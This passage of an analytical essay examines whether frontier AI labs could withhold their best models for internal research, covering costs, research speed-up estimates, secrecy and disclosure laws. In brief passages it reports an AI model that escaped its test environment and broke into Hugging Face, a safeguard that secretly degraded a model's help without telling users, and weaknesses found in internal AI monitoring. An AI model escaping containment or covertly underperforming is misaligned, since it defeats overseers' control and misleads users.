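OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to an Epoch AI newsletter, so a lab that wants more can often outbid another buyer. But Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and warns in its prospectus that these companies compete with it and could put their own needs first. If they did, Anthropic might be unable to get enough chips at any reasonable price, which would raise R sharply.

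Anthropic's split may also show how much it values research. If it was turning customers away for lack of chips but chose not to move more chips from research to sales, it must have valued that research more than the profit from the extra sales. But if it was serving everyone who wanted to buy, the split shows only how much customers wanted to buy. Its large purchases of short-term capacity suggest that demand was close to the limit of what it could serve, at least by the third quarter.

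### Labs that can do without customers

Safe Superintelligence is the best-known example of a lab that has raised a lot of money without selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024. Press reports in April 2025 put its total funding at about $3 billion and its valuation at $32 billion. Its investors funded it knowing that it did not plan to sell a product until it had built a safe superintelligence.

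But $3 billion would have covered about four weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and the company that raised it has not shown that it has a frontier model. Its funding shows that investors will pay for years of research without sales, though perhaps not on the scale that frontier models now require. The company also had no customers to lose, and investors who had agreed to back research without sales had no reason to complain about missing revenue.

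Larger labs have raised far more while losing money, but they could show investors fast-growing sales. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to accounts made public by the journalist Ed Zitron and summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Revenue therefore covered 38 percent of its costs. In March 2026 OpenAI raised another $122 billion, and in May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

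Thanks to such investments, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for about two years with no revenue. Losing $3 billion a quarter by withholding its best model would use up only about 8 percent of that money in a year. Anthropic could therefore survive withholding a model for much longer than it withheld Mythos, as long as it kept selling others. Giving up all sales would be much harder, because spending commitments due within a year would take nearly half of the money.

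Investors' reactions matter more than whether the lab runs out of cash. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation was about 14 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At that ratio, losing $12 billion in annual revenue would reduce the company's value by about $170 billion. Investors might be more forgiving if they knew the company had a better model in reserve, but a lab that kept the model secret from them could not offer that reassurance.

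Investors may not have the power to insist on a release. After the share offering, a company organised by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. These arrangements give its leaders more freedom to withhold a dangerous model than leaders of most companies have, but they don't help if investors sell their shares or refuse to fund the next round of data centres.

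A lab that belongs to a larger company, such as Google, Meta or SpaceX, depends less on its own sales. Google and SpaceX can also make money from a competitor's models. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion worth of computing power through 2029, and Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for hosting. Both companies could use this income to train models that they never sell.

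These companies have so far kept releasing strong models. Epoch AI's list includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and Meta's Muse Spark in April. It marks one Google DeepMind system from May, an AI assistant for mathematicians, as unreleased. A parent company often has good reasons of its own to want a release, because a better model can improve its search engine or office software. But it could put the model into those products without selling direct access, and it could wait much longer to release the model than a lab that has to fund itself.

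A government could pay for a lab with no customers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret, cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Anthropic now spends a third of that $30 billion on computing in a single quarter. A secret state project at the frontier would therefore cost far more, but the United States could afford it if Congress and the president thought national security required it.

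Government money would come with conditions. When Anthropic refused the Trump administration's demand to remove guardrails from its AI in 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Anthropic could refuse partly because it had many other customers. A lab that relied on the government for all its income would find it much harder to refuse.

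## What a lab gains by using its best model for AI research

A lab that can afford to withhold its best model still needs a reason to do it, and faster research is potentially the most valuable one. The lab has little reason to turn customers away if the model speeds up research only slightly, but making research many times faster may be worth far more than the lost sales.

But a lab can use a model for research while selling it. Suppose a model makes the staff's research 1.7 times as fast for a year, so they do 20.4 months of work in 12. If the lab starts selling the model after two months, they can still do nearly all of that work. By releasing the model, the lab loses only the chips needed to serve customers and its lead over rivals who can now buy the same help. A big speed-up is therefore a reason to use the model internally whether or not the lab sells it. The case for withholding it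 depends on how much of the benefit disappears once others have it too.

### Code, time saved and overall progress

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

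Employees also report large gains in their output. In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that by November, staff were informally reporting about 12 times.

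People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Kwa (2026) recalls that in an experiment METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. METR (2026) wrote in May that a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports was little use as evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

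METR's experiment avoided self-reports by randomly choosing which tasks developers could use AI for and comparing how long the tasks took. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. In the raw results, developers worked 4 to 20 percent faster with AI, which METR thinks is too low because the people who gained most from AI had stayed away. The best method for measuring time saved therefore became much less reliable as the tools improved. The results are also weak evidence about a lab's own researchers, who have stronger models and an unusual amount of practice using them.

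Another approach is to ask which parts of the job AI can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database of the tasks in American jobs, lists more than sixty tasks in AI research, such as watching training runs for faults. It scores each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. A score of 4 means AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. The scores are the researchers' own judgments, and they describe who does the work rather than how fast it goes.

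Anthropic now publishes a similar figure, saying that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If that work had once taken 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would require AI to help a lot with the other 74 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power and how well people oversee AI agents.

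A lab deciding whether to sell a model most needs to know how fast its models are improving. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

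*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other labs' models. Messier work may also have sped up less than tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company told METR it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks that even knowledge of how its research works would help its rivals.

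The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone is speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical pace (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A simple calculation gives almost the same result. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, measured in proportional terms, it multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The group's estimate is an interpretation of METR's evidence, so it does not count as a second measurement.

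Anthropic's public statements were more cautious. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research a lot, but by less than double. In September, it said in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it saw no sustained doubling due to AI and that the model was far from replacing its researchers. The unpublished version of the risk report gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently" reach a doubling, its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

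### From eight times the code to twice the progress

These figures are compatible because each measures a different part of the process. Kwa models how an increase in code output affects research output. In the simplest version, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up only coding, a researcher who produces M times as much code gets M^0.5 times as much research done. Eight times the code gives only 2.83 times the research, because extra code is worth less when planning and interpretation have not kept up.

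The real gain is probably smaller. AI speeds up unimportant code more than code that matters, which lowers Kwa's result to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines of code to do the same thing, the result is about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the model behind this estimate.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to

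(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If researchers get 2.5 times as much done with the same computing power, research as a whole becomes only 1.66 times as fast. They would have to get 3.5 times as much done to double its speed.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks a doubling requires much more than that. Unlike Kwa's formula, her calculation accounts for the progress that comes from training models with more computing power, which AI has not sped up. If better methods provide half of normal progress and bigger training runs the rest, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods provide two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, so labour has to rise by the square of those numbers, to between 6 and 9 times its normal level. She gives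 a range of 4 to 9 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration.

The other is that good ideas get harder to find. A lab that moves faster uses up the easy ones sooner, so it needs ever more help from AI to keep up its pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the lab would need about 10 times as much labour. That is close to the 12 times staff report, but both numbers are rough, and self-reports have been badly wrong before.

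### The feedback loop

The gain from internal use can grow because the lab can use the better model it builds for the next round of research. Whether each round is faster than the last depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose AI does all of a lab's research, and each doubling of the AI's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research a month. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and in theory any number of doublings would fit into four years. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. Epoch AI once estimated that if research effort were all that mattered, the doublings would be about as likely as not to keep getting faster.

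AI has become very good at some parts of research, though it does not yet do all of it. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude is given code that trains a small model and has to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

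Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the sessions had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's 64 percent of the time. In November 2025, the figure for the best model was 51 percent. The increase shows that Claude has improved at this task, but not that it has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly.

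Staff time may also limit what a lab gains. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents that work interactively with Anthropic's staff were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. More agents are of little use if nobody has time to check their work, unless other AI systems can check it. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code.

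Lifland and colleagues expect the loop to become much stronger soon. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they think labs will probably have AI in 2027 so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. If so, a lab's calculation about how to use its best model could change completely within a year or two.

### Running short of experiments

In the example of the loop, thinking was the only input to research. Erdil and Barnett, who also argued that broad automation will be worth more than research, object that a lab must run experiments to learn which ideas work, and experiments need chips. If AI made thinking abundant, a lab would soon have more good ideas than it could test.

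Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to computing power, a lab with a σ of 0.7 will raise its ratio of thinking to computing power by about 7 percent. When σ is below 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other only up to a limit, and there is no such limit when σ is 1 or more.

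A standard formula makes this precise. If thinking (L) and experimental computing power (C) start out equally important, research output is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

For labour and capital in American manufacturing, Oberfield and Raval estimated a σ of 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.43. If a lab does ten times as much thinking with the same chips, L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.37, the average of the two terms is 0.69, and Y rises to 2.4. With unlimited thinking, L^ρ falls to zero and Y reaches its maximum of 5.0.

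| Thinking, with the same chips | Research output if σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.7 | 10 | 22 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.0 | No limit | No limit |

Erdil and Barnett conclude that at 0.7, a loop that relied on better software alone would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. The ceiling also depends on how much chips matter to begin with. If experiments had a weight of 30 percent in the formula instead of 50, the ceiling at 0.7 would be nearly 17.

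The figure of 0.7 comes from factories, and Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI research. Kwa estimates an elasticity at Anthropic of probably at least 0.5, but this is for how well coding can replace a researcher's other work, not whether thinking can replace chips. When Kwa and Cotra allow for the need for computing power, they use formulas that assume an elasticity of 1, so their results can't settle the question.

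A lab can also raise the limit. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, and three times as many chips would raise the limit in the example from 5 to 15. AI can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as Claude did when it sped up the code that trains a small model. But that code clearly had a lot of room for improvement if a person could make it four times as fast in a day, and labs have probably optimised their main training systems much more thoroughly.

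Small experiments are not always enough, either. In April, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using $18,000 worth of computing power. But their method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents might have to run much more expensive tests to find methods that do.

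METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. This is the most direct reply to Erdil and Barnett's 2025 claim that automating parts of research had brought only marginal benefits. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

The acceleration so far is also compatible with either view. In Cotra's calculation, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. With an elasticity of 1, this takes 6 to 9 times as much labour, and with 0.7 it takes 12 to 26 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The staff's estimate of 12 is too unreliable to show which view is right. The predictions of the two views differ greatly only at much higher levels of automation.

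### What exclusive use is worth

A lab that withholds its best model frees some chips for research, but probably too few to make up for the lost sales. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's accounts, researchers got about 9 percent more computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go about 4 percent faster, or up to 9 percent if the extra chips also ran more AI researchers. If withholding the model cost $3 billion a quarter in sales, as in the example with Fable, a quarter's research would have to be worth at least $33 billion to make up for the loss, even at 9 percent faster. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

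A lab can also use revenue from sales to buy chips. At an 85 percent margin, sales of $3 billion leave about $2.5 billion, enough to increase Anthropic's computing budget by a quarter. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel, much like the loop that Altman described. If experiments limit the pace of research, a lab needs customers' money even more. Erdil and Barnett add that AI could speed up chip production only if the industries involved used it widely, which gives a lab another reason to sell.

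The lead over rivals can be worth much more than the chips. Suppose the best model multiplies the speed of a lab's research by s, and rivals' own models multiply the speed of theirs by r. If the lab sells its model, rivals can also work at speed s. If it withholds the model for three months, its lead grows by 3 × (s − r) months, where a month is the amount of research people would do in that time without AI. The table shows how much each added month of lead would have to be worth to make up for $3 billion in lost sales.

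| Lab's speed-up (s) | Rivals' speed-up (r) | Growth in the lead | Value of a month's lead needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 months | $10 billion |
| 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 months | $2 billion |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 months | $3.3 billion |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 months | $0.7 billion |
| 10 | 9 | 3 months | $1 billion |

Nobody knows what a month's lead is worth. If a third of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue depended on having the best model, an extra month in the lead would bring in about $1.9 billion. In that case, a lab gains more than it loses by withholding its best model if its research speed-up, s, exceeds its rivals' speed-up, r, by more than about 0.5. The lab would need a speed-up of only about 1.5 if its rivals had no useful AI, but more than 5 if their models gave them 90 percent of its speed-up.

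By this rough measure, a speed-up of 1.7 is not enough to make a lab withhold its best model from rivals that have good models of their own. It might be enough for a lab whose rivals were far behind. A much smaller speed-up would be enough for a lab that expected the winner of the race to take most of the market, because it would value a month's lead far more than a month's sales.

Bottlenecks reduce the advantage of a lab that is far ahead. Suppose its AI does 100 times as much thinking as its people could alone, its rivals' AI does ten times as much, and they all have the same number of chips. With an elasticity of 1, the lab's research goes 10 times as fast and its rivals' 3.2 times. With an elasticity of 0.7, the figures are 3.7 and 2.4, so exclusive use would widen the lead less than a fifth as quickly as it would with an elasticity of 1.

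A lab can try to sell its best model and still keep its lead by limiting what customers can do with the model. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5's safeguard against frontier AI development, it said the safeguard would make the model less effective at such work without telling the user. Anthropic revised that description two days later, and according to the updated system card, such requests now go to an Opus model instead. But this kind of safeguard can protect only part of the lead, because much of AI research is ordinary programming and data analysis, which a lab cannot block without turning away the customers it most wants.

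## Could a lab keep its internal use undisclosed?

A lab that wants to hide a model, and not only delay its release, has to stop outsiders from finding out about it.

Outsiders might want to know whether a model exists, what it can do and how the lab uses it. Few sources cover all three.

| Source | Does the model exist? | What can it do? | How does the lab use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who talk | Yes | Roughly, unless they bring evidence | Yes, for their own part of the company |
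| Investors and securities filings | Only if the lab tells them | Seldom | Only broad categories of spending |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | They may notice a large training run | No | Perhaps whether chips are training models or running them |
| Size of data centres | No | No | No |
| Published results | Yes, if the lab credits the model | At least what the result required | Very little |
| Accidents outside the lab | Yes, if someone traces them | The skill involved | In part |
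| A jump in ability at release | Only afterwards | Only afterwards | No |

### Staff who talk

Employees are the most likely source of disclosures, as the Axios report on unreleased models showed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies also publicly called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to IFP, a think tank. They wrote in their letter that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. From this, the public can infer roughly how capable internal models are, but not which models exist or what each company does with them.

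A secret becomes much harder to keep as more people know it. Suppose each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that n people keep it for m months is then 0.999^(n × m). A thousand people would have about a 1 in 400 chance of keeping it for six months, a hundred people a 55 percent chance, and twenty people an 89 percent chance.

Employees influence one another's decisions about whether to speak out. Those who own shares have a reason to keep quiet, but a frightening discovery could make many of them want to speak at once. A leak also has to be believed. A researcher who says that an internal model now does most of the lab's research may seem to be promoting the company, and taking documents to prove it could get the researcher fired or sued.

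The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, gives some protection to employees who report dangers. A frontier developer may not punish "covered" employees, those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

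Using a powerful model without announcing it is neither of these things by itself. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify for protection. Other employees are still covered by California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects reports of lawbreaking, and using a model secretly may not be illegal.

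### Fewer people, more AI

If AI took over most of the research, a hidden model would be more important and much easier to keep secret. A lab could cut the number of people who know about it from a thousand to twenty. In the example above, that would raise the chance of keeping the secret for six months from 0.25 percent to 89 percent. The lab could move the other researchers to ordinary projects, which would attract less attention than dismissing them. AI could also watch company computers for signs of a leak and give each employee only the information a task requires.

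But each of the twenty who remained would know much more, so any one of them could give a more complete and convincing account. The law might also protect fewer people, because if AI systems assessed the risks, the lab would need fewer of the employees whom SB 53 covers.

AI workers can also give away secrets, and a lab that runs thousands of agents takes that risk with each one. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, which Altman discussed in his July interview, appears to be the one that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A California State Assembly background paper for a cybersecurity hearing described the break-in.

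Labs still need many people. Claude "leads" only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, so a hidden model that was useful across the company would have many human users.

### Money, chips and suppliers

A lab can raise money without telling the public about its best model. It can show the model to a few private investors under a confidentiality agreement, though each investor it tells adds to the risk of a leak.

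A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose more than a private one. In its prospectus, Anthropic revealed its spending commitments and warned that AI might soon double the pace of its progress. But a company can describe such a risk without identifying the model behind it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue over pure silence under a central part of the main antifraud rule, and need a statement that the omission made misleading. The law is stricter about omissions from the registration statement a company files before selling shares, but even there the duty is to include what the rules require, and no rule requires a list of internal models.

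A lab's accounts also show too little detail to expose a hidden model. If 5,000 employees each used $500 of computing power a day on such a model, the total over 90 days would be $225 million, or about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If a lab publishes how it splits computing between customers and research, investors could more easily notice a large shift toward research, but they still wouldn't know what the researchers were running.

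Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the same building can serve customers one month and run internal agents the next. To work out whether a lab has more chips than its customers need, outsiders would need to know how many requests it handles and how much computing each one takes.

Suppliers know more about a lab's computing than satellite images can show. A cloud company can see how many of its chips a lab is using, and it may be able to tell from the traffic between them whether the lab is training a model. Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceX, which both have their own AI labs and therefore a strong interest in what Anthropic is doing. But business partners can keep quiet, as Microsoft did for the five weeks when Bing was running GPT-4 without the public knowing. Google owns many of its data centres and designs its own AI chips, so fewer outsiders are in a position to learn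 how it uses its models.

### Results, accidents and sudden jumps

Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that they had strong unreleased models when they chose to publish the proofs of 2026. A more secretive lab could withhold its results or leave out how it got them.

Accidents that reveal internal use are harder to control. Without the July break-in, people at Hugging Face would have had no reason to think about what OpenAI was testing. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces none of the outside signals that release does, such as users' complaints, independent tests and press coverage. The break-in shows that this claim is slightly too strong, but regulators can hardly rely on accidents to keep them informed.

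A sudden jump in a lab's public models can be a clue to secret internal use, but it comes late. Suppose a lab's internal model gains 2 points a month on some test. If the lab's products always trail that model by six months, they also gain 2 points a month and nothing looks odd. If the products used to trail by two months and the lab lets the gap grow to six, outsiders see a period of slower progress, which could be an ordinary setback. The 8-point jump comes only when the lab cuts the gap back to two months, after the secret use is over.

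Small gaps are even harder to detect from public test scores. METR reported in May 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones, a figure Pistillo cites. Noise in the scores could easily hide a gap of that size.

None of these clues reliably shows how a lab uses a model. To find out, outsiders will mostly have to depend on employees, evaluators the lab lets in, or the law.

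### What the law requires

| Rules in December 2026 | What triggers a duty | Who receives the information | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Internal use: risk summaries. Release: a transparency report | State emergency officials get the summaries, and the public gets the report | The summaries, and redacted parts of published documents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | A new state office and, at release, the public | The summaries, and redacted parts of published documents |
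| EU AI Act and code of practice | Training above a threshold: a notice. Placing on the market: a model report. Coverage of internal use is disputed | The European Commission | Trade secrets and most details of the model report |
| US federal framework | A planned release, if the lab takes part | The federal government | Much of how the framework works |

Under California law, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those for later fine-tuning. If it and its affiliates also had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company reviews those risks when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that the law does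 not define "extensively". The law also does not require a company to announce that it has started training.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The law lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention these summaries.

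Because summaries are due quarterly, a lab can easily use a model internally for a few weeks and announce it before the next summary is due. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. If internal use starts at a random point in a 13-week quarter, the chance that a summary falls due within six weeks is 6/13, or 46 percent. A lab that used a model internally for a year would have to send about four summaries, so the law is better suited to the long secret use that matters most here. Even then, only a few officials would see the summaries, and as Charnock and colleagues observed, the law doesn't specify what a summary must include about internal use.

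Because of the revenue threshold, a lab with no customers, such as Safe Superintelligence, could train a frontier model and use it for years without owing California any summaries, provided it had no affiliate with large revenues. The labs that depend least on sales have the least commercial reason to release anything, and they may also have the fewest duties to disclose. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secret government project could be exempt.

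California's AI safety law requires developers of any size to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and say whether internal use was involved. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI incident. Most of the definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injures nobody is unlikely to meet either part of this definition.

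Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and fines for large developers are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter. A lab also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, so saying nothing is safer than issuing a false denial.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They will also have to report incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely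 with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. Kwon and Casper note that New York, unlike California, requires developers to register, so officials will at least know which companies to ask. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

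### Does European law reach inside the lab?

The EU AI Act does not clearly say whether it covers internal use, but Pistillo argues that it often does. Under Article 2, the Act applies to companies "putting into service" an AI system in the EU, which the Act defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. Recital 97, in the preamble, adds that when a company builds its general-purpose model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as on the market. If a Californian lab gave an internal coding agent to its staff in Paris, the model behind the agent could therefore come under the Act. The same might be true if the agent ran only in California but the lab's European staff used its output.

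Article 2(8), however, exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, and Article 2(6) exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly. On his reading, it would cover an experiment to understand how models work but not an agent that improves the lab's products. He admits that the distinction is unclear, since an experiment may later shape a product.

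Under Recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could argue that this exempts a research model it never sells, but a regulator could answer that the model is essential because the lab uses it to build the models it does sell.

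Article 52 of the EU AI Act contains the earliest reporting duty in any of these laws. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. But a lab that plans never to sell the model might argue that the Act does not apply.

The EU's code of practice sets out how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Companies that sign it agree to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models, and in general terms how they will use other AI to improve it over the next six months. This covers more of what outsiders need to know about automated research than either state law does. However, Kwon and Casper explain that the detailed report is due when a model goes on the market, and that the main document for internal systems is a general safety framework. A lab may therefore not have to describe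 its internal use of a model until it puts that model on the market.

### Washington's early access

The voluntary federal framework provides 30 days of early access before a model's planned release, so the early-access period never starts for a model that a lab doesn't plan to release. Officials might still learn about such a model through testing agreements or contracts, but the framework gives them no right to that information. The public knows little about how the framework works because, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release details by early November.

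The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would let regulators demand a company's code, data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper find that its penalties would apply only to systems released outside the company. Regulators would also have to know which company to investigate, and they would see no sign of a system used only internally.

### Less to disclose while waiting

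Many of these rules come from product safety law, which assumes that the danger begins when customers get the product. California, for example, requires a transparency report when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving the model to selected partners counts as deployment, but giving it to outside testers mainly for evaluation, or to the company's own staff, does not.

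Suppose two large labs finish equally capable models in January. One starts selling its model in March and has to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The other uses its model internally until December, then replaces it with a better one. It sends California about four confidential summaries but never has to publish a report on the first model, even if that model wrote most of the code for the second, which the lab later sells.

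A lab is unlikely to give up billions of dollars in sales to avoid writing a report, and Anthropic published a much longer one on Mythos Preview than the law requires. But if a lab has other reasons to delay a release, these rules let it disclose less while it waits. The lab can also keep changing an internal model, because no customers need a stable version. Kwon and Casper find that neither California nor New York defines which changes a lab must disclose between quarterly reports.

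### Reasons for confidentiality

Labs have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. Charnock and colleagues go through these and suggest a way to deal with each:

- A lab's division of computing power could reveal its strategy to competitors. It could publish a rough summary and give regulators the exact figures.
- News that a lab had moved many chips to internal research might make rivals race harder. Here Charnock and colleagues would keep the details to regulators and to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.
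- The relationship between an internal model and those on sale could reveal a new training run. The lab could tell auditors first and the public after a short delay.
- Regular testing takes time and computing power. A lab could report scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.
- Details of safeguards could help attackers, or a model with goals of its own, to evade them. Trusted outsiders could examine the safeguards instead. One METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses.

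Reputation is the hardest concern to deal with. A lab may not want anyone to know that its agents run for days without supervision, and a confidential report doesn't help if the regulator itself would object. Charnock and colleagues reply that finding such problems before they cause an accident is in a lab's own interest. That may be true, but it is less clear that a lab benefits from telling a regulator that could restrict the work.

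Their proposals would do more to inform governments than the public. A regulator could learn that a hidden model exists, what it can do and how much work it does unsupervised, while everyone else read a summary that omitted the most important facts. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study similarly withheld information from the public. But METR had seen the evidence and could still publish its own conclusion, which is much better than relying on the company's word.

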